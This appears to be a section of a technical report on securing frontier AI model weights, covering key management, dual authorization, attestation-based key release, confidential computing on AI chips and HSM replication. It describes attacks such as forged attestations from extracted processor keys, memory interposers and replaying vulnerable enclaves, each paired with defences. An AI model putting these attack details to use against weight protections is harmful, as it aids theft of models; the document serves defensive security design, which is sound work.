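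Dual authorization is practical for changing the key's access policy but not for every use of the key. If each of the 600 server groups restarts once a week, the KMS receives about 86 requests a day. If two people spent five minutes on each, reviews would take more than 14 hours of staff time a day, and the reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them. It is better to have two people review the policy carefully and let the KMS apply it automatically.

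Software can enforce a two-person rule by holding each change until a second person approves it. The software's administrator must not be able to skip this step, and RAND specifically warns about doing so through "force" options or direct access to the underlying files. A stronger method is to divide the key or an administrator's credential among several people so that none of them can act alone.

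An attacker who has taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change at two in the morning and approve it a minute later. RAND therefore suggests, for SL4, waiting at least 24 hours between proposing and approving any change to the code through which people access the weights, so that others can see the change and block it. The company should apply the same delay to changes to its key policy.

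One person should be able to remove a permission immediately, so that the company can cut off an intruder without delay. Adding a permission should take two people and a day's wait. A malicious employee could then block the servers from obtaining keys, but that would do less lasting harm than a theft. To make collusion harder, the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce suggests rotating the people who approve changes.

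Separation of duties is a related safeguard that gives different people different powers. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published by an industry body for AI developers, recommends both measures, and asks that no person or team be able to carry out operations with a broad impact alone. The example company could divide the work like this:

| Role | What it allows | What an attacker gains by taking over this role alone |
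|---|---|---|
| Storage operator | Copying encrypted checkpoints | Files he cannot read |
| Key administrator | Proposing changes to the key policy | Proposals that still need approval |
| Security reviewer | Approving or blocking those proposals | The power to block changes, or to approve only what others propose |
| Release engineer | Building the program that servers run | A chance to hide a leak in the next version |

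The release engineer can steal the weights without changing the key policy himself. If he hides a leak in a new version of the program and the reviewers add that version to the approved list, the KMS will release the data key to it. So someone else has to examine each new version before the reviewers approve it.

These divisions only work if no account can override them. Many cloud customers have a top-level administrator who can take over any role. The company should keep the master key in a separate account, or with a separate provider, so that its storage administrators have no control over the key.

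### Keeping the key service offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest "controlled availability", which means keeping the KMS disconnected except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. A thief who steals an administrator's password then cannot use it until the next connection.

The benefit depends on how often servers need the key. With 86 restarts a day, they request it about every 17 minutes, so a KMS that connects for each request would hardly ever be offline. The company could instead schedule its routine restarts for one hour a day and leave the KMS disconnected for the other 23. A group that crashes at a random time would then wait about 11 hours on average. If 1% of the 600 groups crash each day, about three would be waiting at any moment, which the company could probably tolerate.

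A site-wide power cut is harder to handle. If it happens just after the hour each day when the KMS is connected, 200 groups stay down until the next day unless staff connect the KMS early. The company needs people on call who can connect it, and an attacker might cause an outage to make them do so. Connecting the KMS automatically avoids the wait but lets whoever controls the trigger bring it online.

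Keeping the master key offline works better for old checkpoints, because staff may need an archived model only a few times a year and can usually wait a day for it. The company could protect its archive with an offline master key and use a different master key for the model in service. An attacker who gained control of the online KMS could not then decrypt the archive.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the KMS to decrypt weights, whether the KMS is online or offline. The log is most useful when normal activity is predictable. If the servers only request the data key for version 8, a single request for version 3 should trigger an alarm. The log belongs on a separate system, so that an administrator who can misuse the key cannot delete the evidence. At SL4, RAND asks for hardware that prevents anyone from editing the log, such as a one-way link to an isolated network.

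### What developers have published

Frontier developers have helped write several public documents on this subject, but these mostly offer recommendations. Anthropic's guide with Pattern Labs is the most detailed about keys, but it presents a reference design and does not describe how Anthropic stores the keys to its own models.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief draws on its member companies' published material and on discussions with their security experts. It recommends strong encryption, such as AES-256, for stored weights and their backups. It also recommends tested recovery procedures, but does not discuss where to keep the keys, who should control them or how to recover a lost one.

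Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from several developers, including Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief. They caution that the people named do not necessarily agree with everything in the draft, so the acknowledgments are not evidence of what either company does.

RAND's SL4 measures include treating details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive, since those details could help an attacker plan. A developer could still disclose whether it or a cloud provider controls the master key, how many people must approve a policy change, and whether it can recover a lost key. Those facts would help an outsider judge the design without helping a thief much.

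## Releasing keys to the servers that run the model

Each time a server group starts, the KMS uses the group's attestation to decide whether to release the data key. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each published how their clouds do this.

### The exchange step by step

Amazon's version uses Nitro Enclaves, locked-down virtual machines that serve as TEEs, as the security firm behind Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) explains. For companies that check attestations themselves, AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists what the signed document contains. In the example company, the exchange could run like this:

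1. The host machine starts the program in a TEE. The platform computes hashes of the program's files, called measurements.
2. The program opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and checks the KMS's certificate. The KMS sends a nonce, here a random number for this exchange only.
3. The program generates a new key pair and asks the platform for an attestation. The platform signs a document containing the measurements, the time, the nonce and the new public key.
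4. The program sends this document to the KMS, along with the wrapped data key.
5. The KMS checks the signature, the measurements and the nonce, and whether this server's account may use the master key.
6. The HSM unwraps the data key, and the KMS encrypts it with the public key from the attestation.
7. The program decrypts the data key with its private key, which has never left the TEE. It loads the weights and then erases both keys.

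An attacker may control the host machine, which carries all these messages, so step 6 encrypts the data key to the TEE. According to AWS, when a request to Amazon's KMS includes an attestation, the reply contains the key only in encrypted form and its plaintext field is empty.

### What goes wrong if a check is missing

Each check stops a different attack:

| Check | What an attacker can do without it |
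|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the manufacturer's root certificate | Write a false attestation that lists the approved measurements |
| The measurements match an approved program | Run his own program in a genuine TEE and receive the key |
| Debug mode is off | Run the approved program and read its memory with a debugger |
| The public key is inside the signed document | Replace it with his own key and open the reply |
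| The nonce is the one the KMS just sent | Reuse an old attestation from a TEE he once broke into |
| The processor belongs to the company | Use a processor of the same type that he has broken elsewhere |
| The account may use this master key | Obtain other models' keys from any server that runs the approved program |
| The KMS's certificate is genuine (checked by the server) | Pose as the KMS and supply a data key of his own |

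An attacker who poses as the KMS could try to make a server load altered weights, but the signed manifest would still expose them.

The nonce matters if an attacker breaks in and steals the private key, because a copied attestation is useless without that key. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI on users' messages inside TEEs, and its attestations originally had neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's device. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one TEE could save its attestation and connection keys and reuse them indefinitely. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists this problem among the eight issues, out of 28, that it rated "High". In the example company, the same flaw would let an attacker who broke into a server group once keep requesting the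 data keys of new checkpoints.

A time limit gives weaker protection than a nonce. Microsoft says tokens from its attestation service are valid for eight hours, and the nonce in its sample token is empty. An attacker who obtained a token, its private key and the server's login could use them until the token expired.

The WhatsApp audits also found that the system did not check whose processor had signed the attestation. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that an attacker could have compromised any processor of the right type elsewhere and used it. A company that owns its servers can prevent this by giving the KMS a list of the processors in them.

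### Choosing the policy conditions

The measurement check depends on what the company writes in its key policy. Cloud services offer conditions of very different strictness:

| Condition | Examples | Who can get the key |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | `ImageSha384` at Amazon, `image_digest` at Google | One build of the program |
| Signer | `PCR8` at Amazon, `image_signatures` at Google, `x-ms-sgx-mrsigner` at Microsoft | Every build that the signer has ever signed |
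| Type of TEE | `x-ms-attestation-type` at Microsoft | Any program in a TEE of that type |

Microsoft's sample policy checks only that the server is a compliant Azure virtual machine with AMD's TEE technology. The only other safeguard is the server's account permission, so an attacker who took over that account could run their own program and receive the key. The sample shows how to write a policy, but it is too loose for model weights.

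With a signer condition, engineers can release a new version of the program without updating the policy. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* recommends combining it with a condition on the host's account role "for the best flexibility". For model weights, a condition on the exact program is the better choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one well-designed loading program can serve many models and may rarely change, so the company would seldom have to update the policy.

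Signing certificates can also cause outages, because an enclave does not start if its certificate has expired. Amazon's sample command lets the user choose how many days the certificate is valid and gives 20 as an example. If the company forgot to renew the certificate and it expired, none of the 200 groups at a site could restart after the next power cut.

In debug mode, Amazon's enclaves report measurements of all zeros, so they fail any policy that lists real values. Google offers policy conditions that distinguish debug images from production ones, including a check for a label called `STABLE`. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed Google's system, warned that a policy without this check could give a debug image access to a company's resources on AWS.

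A strict condition is also ineffective if another rule in the same policy allows decryption without it. AWS warns that if a customer creates a master key without writing a policy, the default policy gives the customer's account full access, including permission to decrypt. Adding a rule for attested servers does not remove that access. The company should test its policy by sending a decryption request from an administrator's account without an attestation and confirming that the KMS refuses it.

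Microsoft's service, described in *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, instead releases the HSM-protected key itself to the TEE. The customer must have marked that key as exportable. If the company released its master key this way, all 600 server groups would receive it, so the company should release only a key that protects a single checkpoint.

### Attesting machines with AI chips

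A large model also needs a TEE that includes AI chips. Google Cloud's Confidential Space service is limited to one graphics chip per attestation, according to the company's *Attestation assertions*. The example model would need at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, so one such attestation could not cover a server group.

Amazon has offered attestation for whole machines since September 2025 (AWS, 2025). The supported machine types include several built for AI, according to AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*. The attested measurements cover the software that the customer installs but not Amazon's own earliest startup code, so the customer has to trust Amazon for that part. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the values for that code are constant so that Amazon can update it safely.

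The measurements also record only how the machine started, so they don't change if an intruder takes over a running server. But if an engineer installs a permanent patch on a running server, the measurements change at the next restart and the server can no longer obtain the key, as AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains. If engineers patched all 200 groups at a site this way, they might not notice the problem until a power cut forced the groups to restart. They should instead build a new image, have it approved and restart the groups from it.

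### Linking the measurement to the source code

Reviewers read source code, but the KMS checks a hash of the finished program. Reviewers cannot tell from the hash which source code went into the program. Someone who controls the build machine could add a few lines that copy out the weights, and the reviewers would approve the resulting hash without seeing those lines.

The company closes this gap with a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. A release engineer and a security reviewer build the program on separate machines and compare the hashes. If they match, the reviewer adds the hash to the key policy. A mismatch may mean that someone has tampered with one of the machines.

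Ordinary builds of the same source code often differ for harmless reasons, such as timestamps and file order. AWS advises developers to remove these variations and to fix the version of every software library and of the base image. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the final packaging of the TEE image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest binary analysis as an alternative, where specialists compare the finished program with the source code. This takes more skill and is more likely to miss a small change.

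Even without a reproducible build, Amazon's attestations keep out anyone who cannot get a program approved, but the AI company has to trust whoever builds the program. Turnkey, a company that runs its own software in enclaves, goes too far in calling the attestations useless without such a build.

Matching hashes do not show that the program is safe. If both machines use the same compromised compiler or library, they produce the same compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which build tools for Intel's enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them. Turnkey reduces this risk by building its own tools, starting with 387 bytes of machine instructions that a person can check by hand.

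### Withdrawing approval from a vulnerable program

Suppose the company finds a flaw in version 12 of its loading program that lets an attacker run his own code inside the TEE. It installs version 13 on all 600 groups but leaves version 12 in the key policy. An attacker who controls one host can start version 12 again, and the program will obtain a valid attestation and receive the data key. He can then use the flaw to steal the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

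The signature, the nonce and the measurement are all valid, so the company can stop the attack only by changing the policy. If the policy lists exact programs, the company deletes one entry. If the policy accepts any program from a given signer, every old version remains acceptable until the company changes the signing key or adds another condition.

The company can remove version 12 before every group runs version 13, because running groups don't need the key again until they restart. Under the rules suggested earlier, one person can remove the old version immediately, while approving the new one takes two people and a day. If 1% of groups crash each day, about six would be offline by the end of that day with routine restarts postponed, or about 86 with routine restarts continuing. A power cut during the wait would take down a whole site, but that is usually a smaller risk than leaving open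 a known way to steal the key.

Once the new version is approved, the company has to replace the old one on every running group. If ten groups restart at a time and each takes 400 seconds to load the weights, the replacement takes just under seven hours. Amazon records the program's hash with each attested request, according to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, so the company can see whether anyone is still trying to start version 12. If an attacker may already have used the flaw to obtain the data key, the company also has to encrypt the checkpoint again.

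Firmware, the processor's built-in software, needs the same treatment. Meta's client first relied on patch levels reported by the firmware, which could misreport them if compromised. Trail of Bits reports that the client now reads them from a certificate signed by AMD and rejects versions below a set minimum. A minimum version is easier to maintain than a list of exact ones. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* includes "greater than" comparisons for this purpose, but Microsoft's walkthrough for virtual machines allows only exact matches, so a company should test a minimum version there before relying on it.

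Cloud providers can also withdraw approval. Google supports each `STABLE` version of its base image for about six months, and from April 2027 it will remove the `STABLE` label after that period, or sooner if it finds a critical vulnerability. This protects customers who forget to update their policies, but it also lets Google stop their servers from obtaining keys. The example company would have to update all its groups at least twice a year and be ready to do so at short notice.

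### How many keys the KMS has to release

With weekly restarts, the KMS releases about 86 data keys on a normal day. A full restart of one site needs 200 keys, and a restart of all three sites needs 600. At ten milliseconds per request, an HSM would process the requests in two seconds for one site and six seconds for all three. If each group consisted of four machines that requested the key separately, the requests for one site would take eight seconds.

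The load on the HSM is small because only the data key passes through it. The 200 copies of a 32-byte key total 6.4 kilobytes, while the groups decrypt 400 TB of weights. If an HSM had to decrypt the weights at, say, 100 megabytes per second, one copy would take five and a half hours and a site restart would take 46 days.

Repeated requests are more likely than the number of servers to overload the HSM. Suppose the KMS comes back after an outage while 800 machines are each requesting the key once a second. The HSM can answer only 100 requests a second, and it may spend much of its time on requests the machines have already abandoned. Each machine should therefore wait a random time before trying again, and wait longer after each failure.

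### Keeping a data key near the servers

Even if the HSM is fast enough, a site can't restart if it has lost its connection to the KMS. A cache running in its own TEE at each site could help by holding the current data key and giving it to local servers after the same checks that the KMS makes.

Suppose the cache contacts the KMS every hour and erases the key after 24 hours without contact. Servers could then restart during any outage of up to 23 hours. If the company withdraws a vulnerable program, the notice might take an hour to reach the cache in normal operation and could take a day during an outage. The later discussion of failover covers this problem.

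A cache also makes the data key easier to steal. If each server group erases the key after the 400 seconds it takes to load the weights, then on a normal day an average of fewer than one group holds the key at any moment. Caches at three sites would hold it all the time. An intruder who already has the encrypted files would need to take only 32 bytes from a cache, whereas stealing the weights from a running group would mean getting 2 TB past the cap on outgoing traffic.

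The cache also has to keep the key through a power cut, because 200 groups will need it afterwards. It can use a backup power supply or store a copy of the key on disk, encrypted with a secret that the cache's own hardware can reproduce.

The company could let each server group store its own encrypted copy of the key, but this would undermine revocation. An attacker could start the old, vulnerable program on one of those servers and have it decrypt the key without contacting the KMS. A single cache per site is safer because it can refuse to give the old program the key. The cache should hold only the key for the model in service, so that a break-in does not expose the archived models. If the company can make the KMS reliable enough, it may not need a cache at all.

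### One data key for all sites or one for each

The company can encrypt the checkpoint once and send the same files to all three sites, or encrypt it separately for each site:

| | One data key | One data key per site |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption time | 400 seconds | 1,200 seconds |
| Signed manifests | One | Three, because the encrypted chunks differ |
| If the key leaks from site A | It opens every copy | It opens only site A's copy |
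| Data to replace after the leak | 6 TB | 2 TB |
| If site A loses its files | It can use site B's files immediately | It also needs access to site B's key |

Using a separate key at each site helps against a thief who has the key from site A and the files from site B. A thief who gets both from site A needs nothing from the other two sites, because all three hold the same weights.

The key policy also has to enforce the separation. Otherwise a compromised server at site A could request site B's key. Google's policies can check which zone a server is in. Amazon's can check the host's account role, and the company could use a different role at each site.

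Backups should have their own data key because they are often less well guarded than the production sites, and the servers that run the model never need to open them. Separate keys for the three sites are also worth having, since they add only about 13 minutes of encryption per checkpoint. The main drawback is that a site that loses its files may be unable to restart until it gets permission to use another site's key, which could take a day. The company could approve an exception in advance, but an attacker at site A could then use it to obtain site B's key.

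## Protecting weights while they are decrypted

Once a server group has loaded the model, neither encrypted storage nor a carefully run KMS protects the weights, because AI chips need them in readable form for calculations. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at this stage. Nvidia was the first to sell it for AI chips, starting with the H100.

### How one chip protects its memory

Nvidia publishes few details of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by watching how Nvidia's software communicates with an H100. They found that the chip cannot provide the protection alone. It depends on a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE on the host processor that runs a whole operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. A group would load its weights like this:

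1. The chip starts its firmware after checking Nvidia's signature on it.
2. The confidential virtual machine and the chip agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it.
3. A firewall on the chip blocks the host from a protected region of the chip's memory and from nearly all of its control registers.
4. The chip signs an attestation with a key that it derives from a secret fixed during manufacture. The virtual machine checks the signature, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the firmware's measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
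5. The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint in its own memory, encrypts it again with a session key and places it in ordinary memory. The chip collects it from there and decrypts it into the protected region.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million register positions from the host. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% with the protection off to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. Nvidia does not document what most of those 1,042 do. They also found that the host can still see and alter some information about the commands it passes to the chip, so an attacker who controls the host might repeat, reorder or drop commands. The leaks the researchers confirmed did not include weights, but they could not inspect Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software, which carries much of the traffic.

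In step 5, the data key and the decrypted weights pass through the host processor's TEE. Anyone who breaks that TEE can take them before the chip's own protection begins. The company therefore has to trust the maker of the host processor as well as Nvidia. If that maker is AMD, the company has to trust its manufacturing, its handling of root keys, its firmware and the service that distributes its certificates, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

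### Splitting the model across several chips

Each server group spreads the model over many chips, so the links between those chips need protection too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Protected traffic between H100s must therefore take a slower route through the host. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both memory and NVLink.

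In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a machine with eight Blackwell B200 chips, each with 183 GB of usable memory. The example model would need at least 11 of these chips, so each server group would have two machines. In their tests, NVLink encryption covered traffic inside the machine, but the company would have to protect the network between the two machines separately. If each chip keeps its own part of the weights, that network mainly carries intermediate results, which can still reveal customers' data.

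Each machine also has to check its own eight chips before it uses the data key. In Nvidia's design, software inside the confidential virtual machine does this. If the KMS verifies only the host's attestation, it relies on the approved program to reject a fake or unprotected chip.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran identical workloads with confidential computing on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low figures, but they also published the configurations that performed badly:

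| Workload on B200 chips | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One chip, patched software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four chips, tuned | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips, tuned | About 3% |
| The same model on eight chips, with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| One chip, unpatched serving software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Protection doesn't slow the chip's calculations, but it adds about 12 microseconds to each command from the host. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, this raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the commands into one, the step took 2.59 milliseconds, compared with 2.50 without protection. Most of the large slowdowns therefore come from software that sends many small commands or waits for each result. Encrypting the links reduces their bandwidth by about 10% to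 18%. Better software can't recover that bandwidth, but it can send less data over the links.

With a 3% loss, the company would need 19 extra server groups to serve the same number of customers. With a 35% loss, it would need more than 320 extra groups, and most companies would probably turn the protection off. The actual loss in the example might be higher than 3%, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure groups that span two machines.

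Loading the weights into the chips is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 GB per second into one protected chip in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. If 16 chips load 125 GB each at the same time, loading takes between 12 and 36 seconds instead of about 2.4. The group already takes 400 seconds to decrypt the checkpoint, so the difference hardly matters.

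Nvidia also disables detailed timing and profiling in this mode, because they could leak protected data. Engineers diagnosing a slow server may therefore want to turn the protection off. They should do so on a separate machine with a less valuable model, and the KMS should refuse to give that machine the real data key.

### Cheap attacks on the host's memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment cost of WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the module for that attack costs less than 50 euros.

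| Attack | What it affects | Equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | Secrets inferred from encrypted memory |
| Battering RAM | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Secrets, and the ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from programs in AMD's TEE |

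SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

Server TEEs encrypt their memory, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. Someone who can watch the memory can therefore recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the result with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that the server version gave this up to protect 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Intel has told them that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with a software update.

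TEE.fail matters most for key release because it exposed attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false attestations for software running outside any TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on a research forum, a false attestation with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level. The team also presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection. They didn't have to break the Nvidia chip because they controlled the software that should have checked it.

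Besides the $1,000 of equipment, an attacker has to open the machine and, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, take over its operating system kernel. But a TEE is supposed to be useful under these conditions when a company rents servers from someone it does not trust. Once an attacker has both kinds of access, the attack takes three minutes according to Schneier and about 15 according to the forum review.

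The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope and lists several recent Xeon generations on which the method works. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. Both replies are consistent with what the companies had promised before, but a buyer who knows only that a TEE protects data "from the cloud provider" could easily expect protection against physical attacks too, since the provider's staff can open the servers.

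*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack needs no physical access and extracts the root seed from which the processor derives its attestation keys. Judging by the paper's title, an attacker who has the seed can probably also derive keys for newer firmware versions. If so, requiring a minimum firmware version in the key policy would not keep the attacker out. The company should remove Milan processors from the list of machines that may receive a data key.

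### How a forged attestation obtains the data key

Suppose an attacker buys a used server with the same type of processor as the company's and extracts the processor's attestation key. He also steals the login of one of the company's server groups, the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key. When he contacts the KMS, it sends him a nonce. He writes an attestation that contains this nonce, the measurements of the approved program and his own public key, and signs it with the extracted key.

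The signature traces back to Intel, the measurements are on the approved list and the nonce is new, so the KMS encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key and sends it to him. He does not need to break the HSM or change the key policy. Reproducible builds and a strict condition on the exact program do not help, because the attacker can copy the approved measurements without running the program.

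The company can stop this attack by giving the KMS a list of the company's processors, as suggested earlier for WhatsApp's system. Chuang and colleagues recommend the same approach and report that several blockchain projects are adopting it. The KMS must read each processor's identity from the manufacturer's certificate, because the attacker can write anything in the document he signs. With two machines per group and two processors per machine, the list would have 2,400 entries.

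Keeping the list correct takes some work:

- A replacement processor needs approval before it can receive a key. Under the rule of two people and a day's wait, a failed processor would keep its server group offline for at least a day. The company can register spares in advance, but it then has to guard the spares as carefully as the machines in service.
- A processor that leaves for repair or resale must come off the list first. Otherwise its next owner could extract a key that the KMS still accepts.
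- The list should record which AI chips belong to which machine, so that nobody can present a chip's attestation from somewhere else.

An attacker now has to extract a key from one of the company's own processors, for example by bribing a technician who replaces memory modules. Locked racks, cameras and a second person present during repairs protect the data key as much as the cryptography does. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it runs, adding its own judgement about their location to the manufacturer's signature. A company that rents its servers has to rely on the provider for this.

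The company may be able to detect a stolen attestation key from the KMS log. Each request in the log should match a restart that the company's own monitoring recorded, so a request from a listed processor without a matching restart is a reason to investigate. If nobody can explain the request, the company should remove that processor from the list and encrypt the checkpoint again.

TEE.fail also strengthens the case for keeping the master key in an HSM. Chuang and colleagues examined Secret, a blockchain network in which every validating machine keeps the same master key in an SGX enclave. They extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. In the example company, the TEEs hold only data keys, so compromising one machine would expose only the model in service.

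### What the SL5 draft asks of AI chips

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues tries to remove the host processor from this arrangement. It asks for an AI chip that protects itself even when an attacker controls the machine around it. Current Nvidia chips meet some of these requirements in part:

| Subject | What the draft asks for | Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage | A dedicated secure component that the host cannot read | The H100 has a permanent identity key that only one of its internal processors can read |
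| Memory isolation | The chip controls access, and the host cannot override it | Blackwell depends on a TEE on the host processor |
| Links | Hardware encryption of all data between chips | Blackwell can encrypt NVLink |
| Tampering | Protection wherever data is readable, including the compute cores | Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Programs | The chip checks a signature on all code before running it | Blackwell's code checks depend on a TEE on the host processor |

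In the draft's design, data stays encrypted until it is inside the AI chip. The chip must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting any output before restoring access. The KMS could then send the data key to the chip itself, and an interposer on the host's memory would capture only encrypted weights. With 16 chips per group, a full restart of one site would require 3,200 keys instead of 200. An HSM that takes ten milliseconds per key would need 32 seconds, which is still much less than the time needed to load the weights.

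Even if each program's signature is checked, a compromised host might copy the weights out by running several approved programs in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences of programs, or the company could combine many operations into a few larger programs and check that no combination of them can leak data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, uses approved sequences and does not require trust in the host processor.

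The draft calls for tamper detection and lists erasing sensitive data as a possible response, but it leaves the choice of mechanism to each company. Erasure is easier to accept in an AI chip than in the only HSM that holds a master key. If a false alarm erases one chip's memory, its group of chips goes offline but can reload the checkpoint once the chip works again. An attacker could still set off alarms to take servers offline.

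The draft also says companies should test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests would catch a missing feature but probably not a backdoor built into the chip, so the draft also calls for protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

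### A module that never releases the weights

A secure weight module would store a model's weights, run the model and release only its answers, much as an HSM stores and uses a key without releasing it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), RAND and others, describes the idea. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for the agenda ranked the module eighth in importance for AI security and confidential computing fourth.

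The module would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. Gekker and colleagues argue that even the best TEE depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. A simpler device gives an attacker fewer places to look for flaws and might allow engineers to prove some of its security properties mathematically.

Inside the module, a write-once memory would hold the weights, and a separate memory would hold prompts, intermediate values and answers. Fixed connections would let the weights reach the circuits that do the calculation, but not the memory that holds the answers. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip attempted an operation outside its short list of permitted operations.

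The agenda divides the work into five projects:

| Project | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| An interface that limits what answers reveal about the weights | HSMs rest on decades of cryptographic research, and AI has no equivalent |
| A chip that can only run models | It needs nearly the power of a full AI chip, while HSMs contain much simpler ones |
| Standards for resisting the most capable states | FIPS 140-3 did not have such attackers explicitly in scope |
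| Attestation, key management and updates | A firmware update can change the measurements that the KMS expects |
| The complete module | It has to combine all the other parts |

Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years from production. They suggest a target of under 10% performance loss, and think the chip's design will limit speed more than the security features will. Nobody has built this hardware, so the target is weak evidence about whether the module would lose more performance than the 3% that Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s.

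The module would still need a KMS, because the company has to send it encrypted weights and a key to decrypt them. An attacker who extracted one module's attestation key could forge an attestation and receive the data key, just as with a TEE today. The tamper protection therefore has to cover the attestation key as thoroughly as the weights. Gekker and colleagues also want designers to decide early who creates and controls the module's keys, since the hardware vendor usually does this for TEEs.

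Even a perfect module would not stop someone from copying a model through its answers. In distillation, an attacker sends a model many prompts and trains another model to imitate the answers. The module could return less detail with each answer, add noise or check for suspicious patterns of prompts, but the first two measures might make the answers less useful to customers. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open problem for many uses of AI.

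## Running several key holders in parallel

A company with a single HSM loses its key service whenever that HSM breaks, so it needs at least one more HSM that can unwrap the same data keys. The usual solution is to copy the master key from one HSM to another without letting anyone on the network between them read it.

### How a master key moves between HSMs

Amazon's cloud makes such a copy when a customer wants to use a master key in a second region, one of the separate areas into which Amazon groups its data centres. The HSMs in different regions are on isolated networks, so a proxy service carries messages between them. AWS's *Replication process for multi-Region keys* gives the steps for copying a key from region A to region B:

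1. The HSM in B generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to A.
2. The HSM in A generates its own temporary pair. It combines its private half with B's public half to compute a secret (a method called Diffie-Hellman) and derives a wrapping key from that secret.
3. A encrypts the master key with the wrapping key and sends it to B, together with A's public half.
4. B combines its private half with A's public half, which gives it the same wrapping key, and decrypts the master key.

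The proxy sees only the public halves and the encrypted master key. A malicious proxy could still send A its own public half in place of B's, and A would then encrypt the master key in a form the proxy could decrypt. To prevent this, each HSM signs its messages with its region's signing key, and every region can check the signatures with the other regions' public keys.

Someone who records these messages and later has a large quantum computer might recover the master key itself. A company that builds a similar exchange should therefore add a post-quantum method, as it would for data keys in transit.

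### Domain keys and new members

Within a region, AWS gives all its HSMs a shared domain key, which AWS's *Keys* describes as a 256-bit AES-GCM key. AWS stores the master keys outside the HSMs, encrypted with the domain key, and any of those HSMs can load one when it needs it. This avoids copying every master key to every HSM, which would be slow in a large service with many of both. According to AWS, a master key is readable only inside an HSM and only while in use.

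Anyone who can add their own HSM to the group can obtain the domain key, and with it every master key it protects. AWS therefore requires a minimum number of its operators (a quorum) to approve a new member. AWS's *Domains and domain state* explains that an HSM then produces a signed list of members and a separately encrypted copy of the domain keys for each one. Nothing changes until each HSM on the list receives a second command, checks it and unpacks the keys.

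Campagna, Cohen and colleagues, several of them at AWS, used proof-checking software to show that this protocol is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. Few commercial services have such strong evidence of security, but the proof covers only the protocol, so the HSM's firmware could still have a fault.

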